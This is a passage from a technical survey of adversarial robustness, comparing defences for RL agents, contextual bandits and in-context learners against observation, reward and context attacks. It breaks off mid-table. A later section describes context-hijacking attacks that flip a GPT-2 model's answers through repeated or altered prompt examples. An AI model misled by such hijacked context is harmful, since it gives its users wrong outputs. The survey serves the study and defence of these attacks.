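SA-Reg gets fairly similar scores in both studies, but SA-ATLA and WocaR-RL do far worse in the 2026 study. One likely reason is that Andam and colleagues ran each method on its own, whereas earlier work usually added SA-Reg or a similar penalty to the other methods. Nakanishi and colleagues added such a penalty to WocaR-RL and PA-ATLA on all three robots in the table, and to SA-ATLA on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

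This removes part of WocaR-RL, whose published design includes a weighted SA-Reg penalty. Liang and colleagues reported that WocaR-RL earned about 20% more reward than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack on Walker2d, with half the training steps. Nakanishi and colleagues found a larger lead, with 3,791 for WocaR-RL and 1,625 for PA-ATLA. In the 2026 comparison, however, PA-ATLA scored 1,624 and WocaR-RL scored 185.

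Training length matters more for methods that train against a learned adversary. Nakanishi and colleagues trained SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA for 10 million steps in total on these robots, and gave some agents a memory of earlier observations. Their SA-ATLA agent for Walker2d had no added regulariser and still kept a reward of 2,359, compared with 222 in the 2026 study. The 2 million steps in the 2026 study may have been too few for an agent and adversary that learn in turn. Training length doesn't explain WocaR-RL's collapse, because Nakanishi and colleagues also trained it for 2 million steps.

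The tests also differ. Nakanishi and colleagues scored only the agent from each method's median training run, over 20 episodes per attack. Their returns are therefore noisier than those of Andam and colleagues, and probably too high where a wider search would have found a stronger attacker.

### Adding SA-Reg to the other methods

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by the three researchers behind Advis, tests the missing regulariser directly. It also introduces RaC, a family of methods that adjust the penalty's strength during training. The table gives worst-case returns against the same 2,328 attackers, with training times on HalfCheetah.

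| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 | 2.2 h |
| RaC-SA | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 | 2.5 h |
| RADIAL | 4,028 | 859 | 543 | 2.4 h |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 | 2.5 h |
| RaC-Radial | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 | 3.0 h |
| WocaR-RL | −89 | 596 | 185 | 2.5 h |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 | 2.8 h |
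| RaC-Mono | 4,670 | 1,157 | 1,603 | 3.2 h |
| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 | 1.7 h |

Adding SA-Reg raises WocaR-RL's worst-case return on HalfCheetah by nearly 4,500 points, putting it above Advis. RADIAL with SA-Reg also beats Advis on HalfCheetah, and both combinations keep about twice as much return as Advis on Walker2d. Advis still leads on Hopper. Its first place in every environment in the first comparison therefore depended on running its rivals without SA-Reg, a low-overhead addition that earlier researchers normally used. Neither 2026 paper tests Advis with SA-Reg, which might improve it too.

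The gain comes with lower reward when there is no attack. Adding SA-Reg to WocaR-RL reduced its reward from 5,666 to 4,786 on HalfCheetah and from 6,403 to 4,800 on Walker2d.

A bound on the lost return explains why RADIAL and SA-Reg work well together. Write $G$ for the gap between an agent's return without attack and under the strongest one. Then

$$G \;\le\; -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^{\text{wc}}}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \;+\; \frac{2\gamma \max|A^{\pi}|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{TV}}\big].$$

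The first term is RADIAL's loss without the clipping. It measures how bad the attacked actions are in the states the agent normally visits. Attacks also lead the agent into states it would not otherwise visit. The second term limits this effect by restricting how much the policy can change, as SA-Reg does.

The corresponding bound for WocaR-RL gives less support. With $\alpha$ for the constant in SA-Reg's own bound, it is

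$$G \;\le\; -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A^{\pi}_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\big] + 2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{TV}}\big],$$

where $A^{\pi}_{\text{wc}}$ is the advantage of an action if attacks follow it. By a standard identity, the first term on the right equals $-G$. Moving it to the left and halving both sides leaves $G \le \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s[D_{\text{TV}}]$, which is SA-Reg's bound again. The theory therefore supports adding SA-Reg, but gives no separate reason to use WocaR-RL's worst-case critic. The case for that critic has to come from experiments.

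### Robustness as a constraint

The weight $\kappa$ on a regulariser is one of its most important settings, and researchers usually choose it by training many agents. RaC sets a limit on the acceptable loss instead. In RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, the policy maximises its ordinary return while an upper bound $C(\pi)$ on the gap stays below a share $\eta$ of that return:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\big(C(\pi) - \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|\big).$$

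Here $\pi_k$ is the policy before the update. The weight $\lambda$ rises when the bound exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. RaC-SA uses SA-Reg's bound, and RaC-Radial uses the two-term bound above. RaC-Mono instead requires that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next.

The RaC agents' results are strong but uneven. RaC-SA scores 1,006 points more than SA-Reg on HalfCheetah and 3,465 more on Walker2d, but 55 fewer on Hopper. RaC-Radial has the best worst-case result on Walker2d but does worse than plain RADIAL on HalfCheetah. RaC-Mono beats WocaR-RL in every environment tested, but on Walker2d it retains little more than a third as much as WocaR-RL with SA-Reg. Combining the results of the two 2026 papers puts RaC-SA first on HalfCheetah, Advis first on Hopper and RaC-Radial first on Walker2d.

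The limit $\eta$ isn't a guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest reward of $R_{\max}$, SA-Reg's bound is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$ times the average change in the action probabilities, while the discounted return is at most $100\,R_{\max}$. A limit of 20% would require an average change below 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice, the method drops part of the bound and rescales its gradient so that the penalty does not overwhelm the reward. The Hopper agent that RaC-SA trained with a limit of 20% lost 53% of its return under the worst attack.

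So $\eta$ is another setting to tune, though perhaps an easier one. Of the three values tested, 20% gave the most consistent results. Under the Robust SARSA attack, RaC-Radial's return on HalfCheetah was 4,680 with a limit of 20% but only 888 with a stricter limit of 10%. RaC-SA's return on Walker2d fell from 4,858 at 10% to 1,679 at 50%.

RaC-SA takes about 19 minutes longer to train than SA-Reg, and RaC-Radial about 29 minutes longer than RADIAL with SA-Reg. Andam and colleagues report training times of 1.2 hours for ordinary PPO, 2.5 for SA-ATLA and 4.6 for PA-ATLA. They also report 0.9 hours for Advis in their main comparison, where it collected data from five copies of the environment at once and used larger batches. The 1.7 hours in the table come from a run that used two copies and a batch size close to that of the other methods.

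### Robust training with old experience

PPO discards its data after each round of updates. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC store past steps and reuse them many times, so they need far less interaction with the environment. Learned adversaries fit poorly with off-policy training because the agent keeps changing, and the adversary needs fresh episodes against the current agent.

VALT, a method from Nakanishi and colleagues, avoids training a separate adversary. For a fixed policy, the adversary gains whatever the agent loses, so a state's value to the adversary is the negative of its value to the agent. One critic can therefore serve both. It learns from stored steps to estimate the agent's future reward if an attacker falsifies the observations that follow, and it can also be used to identify the most harmful false observations.

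The method has two versions. VALT-EPS mixes random observations with the most harmful one that a two-step PGD search can find. VALT-SOFT trains a network to produce false observations with probability

$$\nu(\hat s \mid s) \;\propto\; p(\hat s \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(-V(s, \hat s)/\alpha\big),$$

where $p$ is uniform over the allowed set, $V(s,\hat s)$ is the value that remains if the agent acts on $\hat s$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ now sets how strongly the adversary prefers harm. If two observations leave values of 10 and 8, the more harmful one is 7.4 times as likely when $\alpha = 1$ and 1.2 times as likely when $\alpha = 10$. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that this softer opponent makes training more stable than a search for an exact balance between agent and adversary.

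They compared both versions with ordinary SAC, SAC with SA-Reg, and SAC trained alternately with a PPO adversary. The table again gives the return without attack, then the lowest return under attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 10,985 / −51 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
| SAC with SA-Reg | 6,350 / 2,026 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 |
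| SAC with PPO adversary | 7,487 / 1,823 | 3,359 / 3,198 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 6,351 / −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 6,027 / 4,647 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,332 / 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 5,881 / 3,584 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

VALT's advantage over the other SAC agents is large on HalfCheetah and Ant. Both versions of VALT also used SA-Reg on those robots, so their lead over SAC with SA-Reg reasonably indicates how much the built-in adversary adds. On Hopper there was little to improve, since even ordinary SAC lost only 7% of its return. On Walker2d, SAC with SA-Reg alone did best. PPO with SA-Reg kept a return of 3,196 on Ant, more than either version of VALT.

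Protection also lowers reward on HalfCheetah, where ordinary SAC earns almost twice as much as VALT-EPS when nobody attacks. By the same calculation as before, ordinary SAC earns more on average unless an attacker interferes in more than about half of the episodes.

VALT's main practical benefit is that it needs less interaction with the environment. It used 1 million steps on HalfCheetah, 0.5 million on Hopper, 1.5 million on Walker2d and 3 million on Ant, while SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA each used 20 million on Ant and 10 million on each of the others. This matters most for a physical robot, where each step takes real time. The saving in computation is smaller, because SAC updates its networks after every step and VALT-EPS runs a PGD search within the updates.

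The shared critic is also useful to an attacker. On HalfCheetah, the most damaging attack on VALT-EPS was PGD guided by the agent's own critic. It lowered the return to 4,647, while no learned adversary lowered it below 5,216. An attacker with access to such a critic may not need to train an adversary.

Nakanishi and colleagues also tried to combine WocaR-RL with SAC. The combination learned well at first, but training collapsed on all four robots as the budget grew. They suspect the policy had too little chance to learn from attacked observations, because this version used no adversary when updating it.

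### Atari games

Robust training has worked more reliably for agents that play video games with DQN than for agents that control robots. DQN picks the move with the highest estimated value. If the chosen move's value has a lower bound of 5.0 and every other move's value has an upper bound of 4.8, no perturbation within the budget can change the move. But a robot's motor command usually shifts a little with any change in the observation.

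Liang and colleagues trained DQN agents with three of the regularisers and attacked them with a budget of 3/255. The table gives average scores for two of the four games.

| Game | Method | No attack | PGD | Attack on preferred move | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ordinary DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −9.7 | −19.0 |
| | SA-Reg | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.7 |
| | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 |
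| | WocaR-RL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| BankHeist | Ordinary DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| | SA-Reg | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| | RADIAL | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
| | WocaR-RL | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

Under attack, ordinary agents lose almost completely at Pong, while agents trained with any of the three regularisers win, without lowering their clean scores. On BankHeist, the regularisers lower the clean score by 5% to 10%. PGD barely hurts the robust agents, but PA-AD, whose adversary plans ahead, reduces WocaR-RL's BankHeist score by more than a third and the others' by more than half. WocaR-RL's advantage is therefore clearest against the kind of attacker its worst-case critic is designed to account for. The same holds in RoadRunner, where PA-AD reduces an ordinary agent's score from 45,527 to 203, and Liang and colleagues report that WocaR-RL scores 539% more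 than RADIAL.

WocaR-RL took about 18 hours to train on 6 million frames, compared with 17 for RADIAL and 35 for SA-Reg. Sun and colleagues offered no DQN version of their PA-ATLA method because training two DQN learners in turn takes a lot of computation.

The Atari scores come from a much less thorough test than the 2026 robot scores, using three kinds of attack instead of thousands of trained attackers. Only one of the three, PA-AD, was learned, and its success depends on its training settings. The large gains over ordinary DQN would probably remain under a wider search for attacks, since ordinary agents fail under simple PGD, but the ranking of the robust methods might change.

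## How are contextual bandits attacked and defended?

A contextual bandit is simpler than an agent that walks or plays a game, because its actions don't affect which context comes next. But it learns while in use, so an attacker who alters a few rounds can change its choices in all later rounds.

### How LinUCB and NeuralUCB choose

On the news site from the earlier example, the algorithm scores every article for a reader with features $x$, shows the highest-scoring one, and updates its estimate for that article based on whether the reader clicked.

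LinUCB, a standard algorithm for rewards that depend linearly on the context, gives article $a$ the score

$$\langle \hat\theta_a, x\rangle + \beta\sqrt{x^\top V_a^{-1} x}, \qquad V_a = \lambda I + \sum_s x_s x_s^\top .$$

The first part is the reward estimated by a regression on the readers who have seen the article. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The sum in $V_a$ runs over those same readers, $\lambda$ is a small constant, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the algorithm explores.

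Suppose $x = (1, 0)$ for a sports fan and $(0, 1)$ for a politics fan, and the site has shown an article to 100 sports fans and no politics fans. With $\lambda = 1$, the square root is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10, for the next sports fan and 1 for the first politics fan. The large bonus makes the site try the article on politics fans even if its estimate for them is zero.

NeuralUCB replaces the linear estimate with a neural network. Qi, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Neural Contextual Bandit against Adversarial Corruptions*, build on its score, which has the form

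$$f(x;\theta) + \gamma\sqrt{g^\top \Sigma^{-1} g / m},$$

where $f$ is the network's estimate, $g$ is its gradient with respect to the weights, $m$ is the width of the network and $\gamma$ sets the amount of exploration. The matrix $\Sigma$ plays the role of $V_a$, with gradients in place of features. The bonus is small if changing the weights would affect this estimate in much the same way as the estimates for earlier choices.

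### Why regret replaces accuracy

A bandit has no separate test phase, so the mistakes it makes while learning count. Some of those mistakes are also worse than others. Showing an article with a click rate of 0.59 instead of the best one, at 0.60, loses very few clicks, but it would count as a full error if we measured accuracy.

Regret accounts for both. Without an attacker, LinUCB's regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $d\sqrt{T}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so with four times as many readers, total regret only doubles and the average loss per reader halves. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the site isn't improving. A tester has to calculate regret from the true rewards, because the site's own records may show no loss after an attack.

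### Attacks on rewards, actions and contexts

An attacker can falsify clicks or readers' features. They can also replace the article the algorithm chose with another, so that the algorithm attributes the reader's response to the wrong article.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple attack that changes an agent's actions. If the agent picks an action the attacker wants, the attacker does nothing. Otherwise, the attacker substitutes the worst action available, so every unwanted action appears to turn out badly. They prove an upper bound on the number of substitutions that rises with the agent's regret. Attacking an agent that learns quickly therefore takes fewer substitutions, because the agent soon stops trying the actions that the attacker punishes.

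Attacks on a bandit's rewards exploit the same weakness. Suppose every reader has the single feature $x = 1$, article A has a click rate of 0.6 and article B has 0.4. The attacker wants the site to show B, so it deletes every click on A. With $\lambda = \beta = 1$, the score of A after $n$ showings is

$$0 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}.$$

If we replace B's random clicks with their average, its score approaches 0.4 from above. A's score falls from 0.41 after five showings to 0.38 after six, which is below B's, so the site shows A at most six times. The attacker deletes about four clicks, and the site loses about 2,000 clicks over 10,000 readers. B looks like the better article in the site's records.

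LinUCB's $\beta^2$ grows with the logarithm of $T$, and LinUCB can still choose A until $n$ is about $\beta^2/0.4^2$. The number of clicks to delete therefore also grows only logarithmically in $T$.

Garcelon and colleagues prove a general version. Their attacker replaces the reward of every unwanted action with random noise around zero and leaves the wanted action alone. This works against any algorithm whose average regret would normally shrink to zero, because such an algorithm must eventually stop choosing actions that seem worthless. They describe the total change the attacker makes as logarithmic in $T$, but their detailed bounds for LinUCB grow as the square of the logarithm for this attack and the cube of the logarithm for an attack on contexts. Both bounds are still a vanishing share of $T$.

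The attack was tested on four algorithms over a million rounds. On simulated data, it made the algorithms choose the target action more than 97.8% of the time on average. On two sets of real ratings, Jester (jokes) and MovieLens (films), the average was above 94%, and the worst single result was 77%.

Their context attack multiplies the reader's features by a constant whenever LinUCB is about to choose an unwanted action. Suppose the attacker shows the site $x = 5$ instead of $x = 1$ for readers who see A. The true click rate is still 0.6, so the regression attributes 0.6 clicks to five units of the feature and predicts 0.12 for a normal reader, well below B's 0.4. The harm comes entirely from what LinUCB learns, because scaling the features doesn't change which article it shows in the current round.

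The table shows how often each algorithm chose an action from the attacker's target set without and with this attack. The target set contained 30% of the actions.

| Algorithm | Simulated | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 28.9% → 98.6% | 26.6% → 98.4% | 31.1% → 99.6% |
| ε-greedy | 25.7% → 89.7% | 25.9% → 99.9% | 31.8% → 99.9% |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 27.2% → 30.9% | 26.1% → 97.3% | 33.2% → 98.8% |

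ε-greedy occasionally picks an action at random, and Thompson sampling draws its estimates at random from the range it considers plausible. The attacker must predict the next choice, which randomness makes harder, but the protection largely disappears on the real data.

Garcelon and colleagues also consider an attacker who controls only one reader's device, for example through malware. This attacker made LinUCB choose the worst action for that reader in 88% of visits on simulated data and almost all visits on the real data. The attacker has to change the features at every visit, so the total amount of change grows in proportion to the number of visits.

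### Why discarding odd rewards is not enough

A natural defence is trimming, which discards the most extreme rewards before computing the estimate. It does little when rewards are clicks, because a deleted click looks the same as a reader who wasn't interested. It also fails if the attacker falsifies every reward for an action, because the rewards left after trimming are false too. Garcelon and colleagues note that the random rewards in their attack are hard to detect without prior knowledge, although a site with older data could compare each action's average reward with its past average.

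Some earlier defences repeat each action many times, so that a few false rewards have little effect on its average reward. This works when the available actions stay the same, but in a contextual bandit each reader brings new features, so the site can't repeat an identical choice.

### Wider confidence bounds

*Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2021) proposes a larger bonus as a defence. Let $C$ be the total size of the attacker's changes. In the example with A and B, an attacker with $C = 4$ can lower A's estimate after $n$ showings by at most $4/(n+1)$. If the site adds that amount to the bonus, A's score after six showings without a click is $0.38 + 0.57 = 0.95$ instead of 0.38. The site keeps showing A until the attacker has used up the budget $C$, and genuine clicks then restore the estimate.

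With many features, Ding and colleagues' method needs a larger allowance, and the site must know an upper limit on $C$. Their method for an unknown $C$, RobustBandit, divides the run into blocks. For each block it restarts its estimates and picks a guess for $C$ from 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, favoring guesses that have earned more reward. RobustBandit also has a guarantee against altered contexts, where $C$ is the sum of the changes to every action's features.

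### Less weight for uncertain observations

A large bonus makes the site explore too much, even in rounds that nobody attacked. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, instead limit how much any false reward can influence the estimate. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, gives each observation in the regression the weight

$$w = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\alpha}{u}\right\},$$

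where $u$ is the uncertainty at the time of the choice, meaning the square root in LinUCB's bonus without $\beta$.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the next sports fan in the earlier example has full weight and the first politics fan has a weight of 0.1. A false reward of size 1 can disturb the estimate by about $w \times u$, in units of its uncertainty. Under ordinary regression, the disturbance could be about 0.1 for the sports fan and 1 for the politics fan. The weights lower the politics fan's figure to about 0.1 as well, without the algorithm having to find out which rewards are false.

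All the changes together can therefore disturb the estimate by at most $\alpha C$. Setting $\alpha$ to about $\sqrt{d}/C$ keeps this near $\sqrt{d}$, about as large as the effect of ordinary noise, so the coefficient $\beta$ can stay near $\sqrt{d}$ as well. Rounds with full weight then add about $\beta\sqrt{dT} = d\sqrt{T}$ to the regret, and rounds with reduced weight add about $\beta d/\alpha = dC$. Up to constants and logarithms, the result is

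$$R_T \lesssim d\sqrt{T} + dC .$$

The result assumes that the expected reward is linear in the features, with the same weights for every action. The feature and weight vectors must have bounded length, and very large noise must be rare. The attacker may see the learner's choice before changing the reward, but it can't alter contexts.

The next table compares this with the methods of Ding and colleagues. The last column gives the value of each formula at $d = 10$, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $C = 10$. These values leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparing the formulas but don't predict actual regret.

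| Defence | Needs to know $C$? | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger bonus | Yes | $d\sqrt{T} + dC\sqrt{T}$ | 110,000 |
| CW-OFUL | Yes | $d\sqrt{T} + dC$ | 10,100 |
| RobustBandit | No | $\sqrt{d}\,(C+1)\,T^{3/4} + d^{3/2}C\,T^{1/4}$ | 1,110,000 |
| CW-OFUL, assuming $C \le \sqrt{T}$ | No | $d\sqrt{T} + d\sqrt{T}$ | 20,000 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret in this example can't exceed a million anyway, so RobustBandit's guarantee adds nothing. The algorithm may still help in practice, since regret bounds like this one describe the worst case.

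The term $dC$ is close to the best possible. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) explains part of it by showing that an attacker with budget $C$ can hide all information from the learner for about the first $C$ rounds.

Definitions of $C$ differ. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) counts the corrupted rounds instead of adding up the changes, and lets the attacker replace both the context and the rewards in those rounds. A change of 0.1 in each of ten rounds gives $C = 1$ under He and colleagues' definition but $C = 10$ under this one.

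### What an unknown budget costs

A site rarely knows how much an attacker will change. If it runs CW-OFUL assuming that $C$ is at most $\sqrt{T}$, and the attacker exceeds that, regret can grow in proportion to $T$. He et al. prove that a better algorithm cannot avoid this. For any algorithm that guarantees regret of at most $R$ without an attack, total corruption on the order of $R/d$ is enough to cause linear regret on some problem.

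Contextual bandits also face a trade-off between clean and robust performance. With ten features and a million readers, the best possible regret without an attack is on the order of 10,000. Against an algorithm that achieves this, an attacker needs a total change on the order of 1,000, or one false click per thousand readers. An algorithm can tolerate more only by accepting higher regret when nobody attacks.

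It also explains how these guarantees fit with the attack of Garcelon and colleagues, which works against every algorithm that learns well. The total corruption the attacker needs grows with a power of $\log T$ against LinUCB, but has to grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ against CW-OFUL. The defence therefore makes the attack much harder but doesn't rule it out.

### R-NeuralUCB

Qi and colleagues adapted the weighting idea to neural networks. Their R-NeuralUCB trains a separate set of network weights for each action it is considering, with the loss

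$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_s w_s\,\big(f(x_s;\theta) - r_s\big)^2 + \frac{m\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2 .$$

The weight $w_s$ falls when the past observation or the action under consideration is uncertain. When the weights are small, the second term dominates and keeps the network near its random starting point $\theta_0$. The experiments saved computation by fine-tuning the network from the previous round instead of training from scratch.

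Qi and colleagues derive a regret bound for ordinary NeuralUCB in which corruption adds a term proportional to $C\sqrt{T}$. For R-NeuralUCB, the added term is $C\tilde d/\mu$, which has no $\sqrt{T}$ factor, and the algorithm doesn't need to know $C$. Here $\tilde d$ is an effective number of features, and $\mu$ depends on how the network's gradients vary across the data. He and colleagues proved their limit for an unknown $C$ with linear rewards, which are a special case of this problem. On the hardest problems, $\tilde d$ must therefore be large or $\mu$ small, so the bound is less of an improvement than it first appears.

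In experiments over 10,000 rounds on MovieLens, Amazon reviews and MNIST, R-NeuralUCB had lower regret than NeuralUCB, though Qi and colleagues show that comparison only in graphs. They give numbers for a simpler version, which weights past observations but uses one network for all the actions. On MNIST, with labels altered in 2,000 rounds, the simpler version's best regret was 2,103 (standard deviation 119), and R-NeuralUCB's was 1,989 (standard deviation 67). The difference is about as large as the larger standard deviation, so separate networks may add little here. A regret of 1,989 means the algorithm picked the right digit in about 80% of rounds.

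### AdvBandit

*An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) introduced AdvBandit, an attack that allows a direct comparison of ordinary and robust neural bandits. The attacker alters contexts and sees only the contexts and the victim's choices. It fits a model that imitates the victim, uses PGD on that model to find harmful changes, and saves its budget for promising rounds. It also runs a second bandit that learns how to balance damage against the risk of detection.

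The tests lasted 5,000 rounds, and AdvBandit attacked about 200 of them. In each round the victim chose among ten items, only one of which gave a reward. In the Yelp and MovieLens data, the rewarded item was a badly rated restaurant or film. In Disin, a collection of real and fake news, it was the fake article. The table shows the attack's success rate against five victims on Yelp.

| Victim | Attack success |
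|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | 78.8% |
| Neural-LinUCB | 76.6% |
| NeuralTS (neural Thompson sampling) | 66.0% |
| RobustBandit | 58.2% |
| R-NeuralUCB | 53.4% |

R-NeuralUCB suffers about a third fewer successful attacks than NeuralUCB, even though Qi and colleagues designed it to resist false rewards, not false contexts. The exact rates are doubtful, because other parts of the paper give attack success rates of 42% for R-NeuralUCB, 41% for RobustBandit and 57.8% for NeuralUCB. In both sets of figures, R-NeuralUCB and RobustBandit do better than NeuralUCB but still fail in a large share of attacked rounds.

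Telikani and Gandomi report that AdvBandit causes 2.8 times as much regret as five rival attacks, but their results with different budgets don't support so large a lead. At every budget in that comparison, AdvBandit caused between 1.3 and 1.9 times as much regret as the best rival. With 200 attacks on R-NeuralUCB and Yelp data, for example, AdvBandit caused a regret of 393 and the best rival 231, a ratio of 1.7. Elsewhere the paper gives AdvBandit's regret in the same setting as 573 and 673. AdvBandit is probably the strongest of the six attacks, but by an uncertain margin.

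The attack's strength depends on both how it changes the context and when it does so. In one set of results, the full attack caused a regret of 673, compared with 134 when the context changes were random and 289 when the timing was random. Qi and colleagues chose which rounds to corrupt at random, so their experiments probably understate what a selective attacker could do to R-NeuralUCB.

### Comparing results across studies

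These bandit studies each use their own tests, unlike RobustBench, which runs the same attacks on every classifier in a track. A defence's regret in one study is therefore a poor guide to how it would rank in another. Qi and colleagues corrupt rewards by fixed rules, such as swapping the digit 2 for 7. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* uses four attacks, including a version of Garcelon's whose target changes from round to round.

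Telikani and Gandomi's version of the Garcelon attack searches for changes by estimating gradients, whereas the original replaces rewards or scales contexts. Two of their other baselines come from work on image classifiers and graph networks, which don't learn while under attack. Weak results for these baselines may therefore reflect how Telikani and Gandomi adapted them more than how well the original methods work.

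A shared test would need to fix the data, the definition of $C$ and the attacker's knowledge, include attacks tuned to each defence, and report regret without an attack. In the Yelp tests, a wrong choice adds at most 1 to regret, so the 200 attacked rounds can directly account for at most 200 of the victim's regret of 393 under AdvBandit. The rest could come from lasting damage to the victim's estimates or from ordinary mistakes made while learning. Separating the two would require a published regret figure for the same victim without an attack.

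## Can a model that learns from examples in its prompt be made robust in advance?

Unlike a bandit, an in-context learner can get its defence in advance, from the training that sets its weights. How well this works depends on whether the attacker changes the examples in the prompt (hijacking) or only the query. (False rewards in a prompt, which Sasnauskas and colleagues study, are a special case of altered examples with a training method of its own.)

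### One false example

Anwar and colleagues gave transformers prompts with 40 solved examples of a linear rule, using a new rule for each prompt. Their simplest model is a one-layer linear transformer, which leaves out the softmax that normally turns attention scores into proportions. Training leads this model to carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples. Apart from a fixed rescaling, its prediction is

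$$\hat y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\langle x_i, x_{\text{query}}\rangle .$$

Each example adds a term to the sum, and nothing limits the size of that term. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, all 40 examples have $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, and the query is 1. The model predicts 2. An attacker can make it predict 10 by changing one label to 322, since $(39 \times 2 + 322)/40 = 10$.

Anwar and colleagues prove that an attacker can force any chosen output in this way by altering either the label or the input of a single example. The theorem allows a change of any size, and a label of 322 stands out among labels of 2. The theorem therefore shows that the model cannot discard outliers, but it does not show that small changes are dangerous. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, has a similar weakness.

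The false examples calculated for the linear transformer increased the errors of larger transformers in the style of GPT-2, but did not push their predictions to the chosen value. But this gives little protection, because attacks that used the larger models' own gradients did succeed. Altering one input was enough to bring the prediction very close to the target, while attacks on labels generally had to alter several.

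Attacks also carried over poorly between large GPT-2-style models that differed only in their random starting weights, though they carried over well between models with three or six layers. Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn different ways to solve the same task. If so, an attacker without access to the target's weights would have trouble building a good substitute model.

### Training against hijacking

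To train against these attacks, Anwar and colleagues used five gradient steps to alter one or three examples in each training prompt. They compared training a model this way from scratch for 500,000 steps with training an ordinary, already trained model this way for another 100,000. Both methods gave similar, large gains in robustness to the type of attack used in training, so a developer can harden an existing model instead of starting again.

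Models trained against three altered examples also resisted attacks that altered seven. Training against altered inputs reduced accuracy on clean prompts very little, while training against altered labels reduced it moderately. Longer prompts improved robustness when the number of altered examples stayed the same, but not when their share of the prompt stayed the same. The tests used gradient attacks, so they may overstate robustness if the training masked the gradients.

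### Does a deeper model resist better?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, study an attacker who can add only true statements. GPT-2 completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". If the prompt first repeats that Nadal is not good at playing basketball, the answer changes to "basketball" after two repetitions in the 12-layer version of GPT-2, eight in the 24-layer version and eleven in the 36-layer version. The deeper versions are also wider, so this comparison alone doesn't show that depth makes the model more resistant to the attack.

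Their theory isolates the effect of depth. A linear transformer with $L$ layers can carry out $L$ steps of gradient descent on the examples, starting from a rule stored in its weights. The attacker repeats one example $N$ times. It lies just across the decision boundary from the query, so its correct label is the opposite of the query's, and each gradient step pulls the model away from its stored rule. If the training prompts had $n$ examples, the best step size is about $1/(nL)$, so a deeper model takes more steps but smaller ones. The resulting limit on the error rate is

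$$c_1 - c_2\left(1 - \frac{a}{L}\right)^{L}, \qquad a \approx \frac{Nd}{n},$$

where $d$ is the number of input values, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants, and the expression for $a$ leaves out constants and logarithms. If $a = 0.5$, the power is 0.50 for one layer, 0.56 for two and 0.60 for eight, and no depth can raise it above 0.61. Training on prompts twice as long halves $a$ and raises the one-layer value to 0.75. The formula therefore supports some benefit from depth, but more from long training prompts. In experiments with linear transformers, both helped, though accuracy still fell towards 50% as the attacker added examples.

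Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding layers. This is compatible with Li's result because the settings differ. In Li's tasks, the correct rules point in broadly the same direction, so the model can use stored knowledge, and the attacker uses the same kind of example against every model. In Anwar's tasks, the rules have no common direction, so the model depends entirely on the prompt, and the attacker tailors the false examples to each model.

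### Learning which features to trust

If the attacker can change only the query, the examples remain reliable, and the model can learn from them which features to rely on. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) proves this for a one-layer linear transformer. In each training task, one feature equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the others are only weakly related to it. The feature that equals the label differs from task to task. The attacker can change every value of the query by up to $\epsilon$.

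Under ordinary training, the best parameters make the transformer add up the query's feature values with equal weight, so the examples in the prompt affect the size of the output but not its sign. Under adversarial training with a suitable budget, the transformer instead weights each feature by how strongly it is associated with the label in those examples.

Suppose a task has one strong feature that averages 1 in the direction of the label, 50 weak features that average 0.1, and a budget of 0.15:

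| Weights | Average score without attack | Loss under attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
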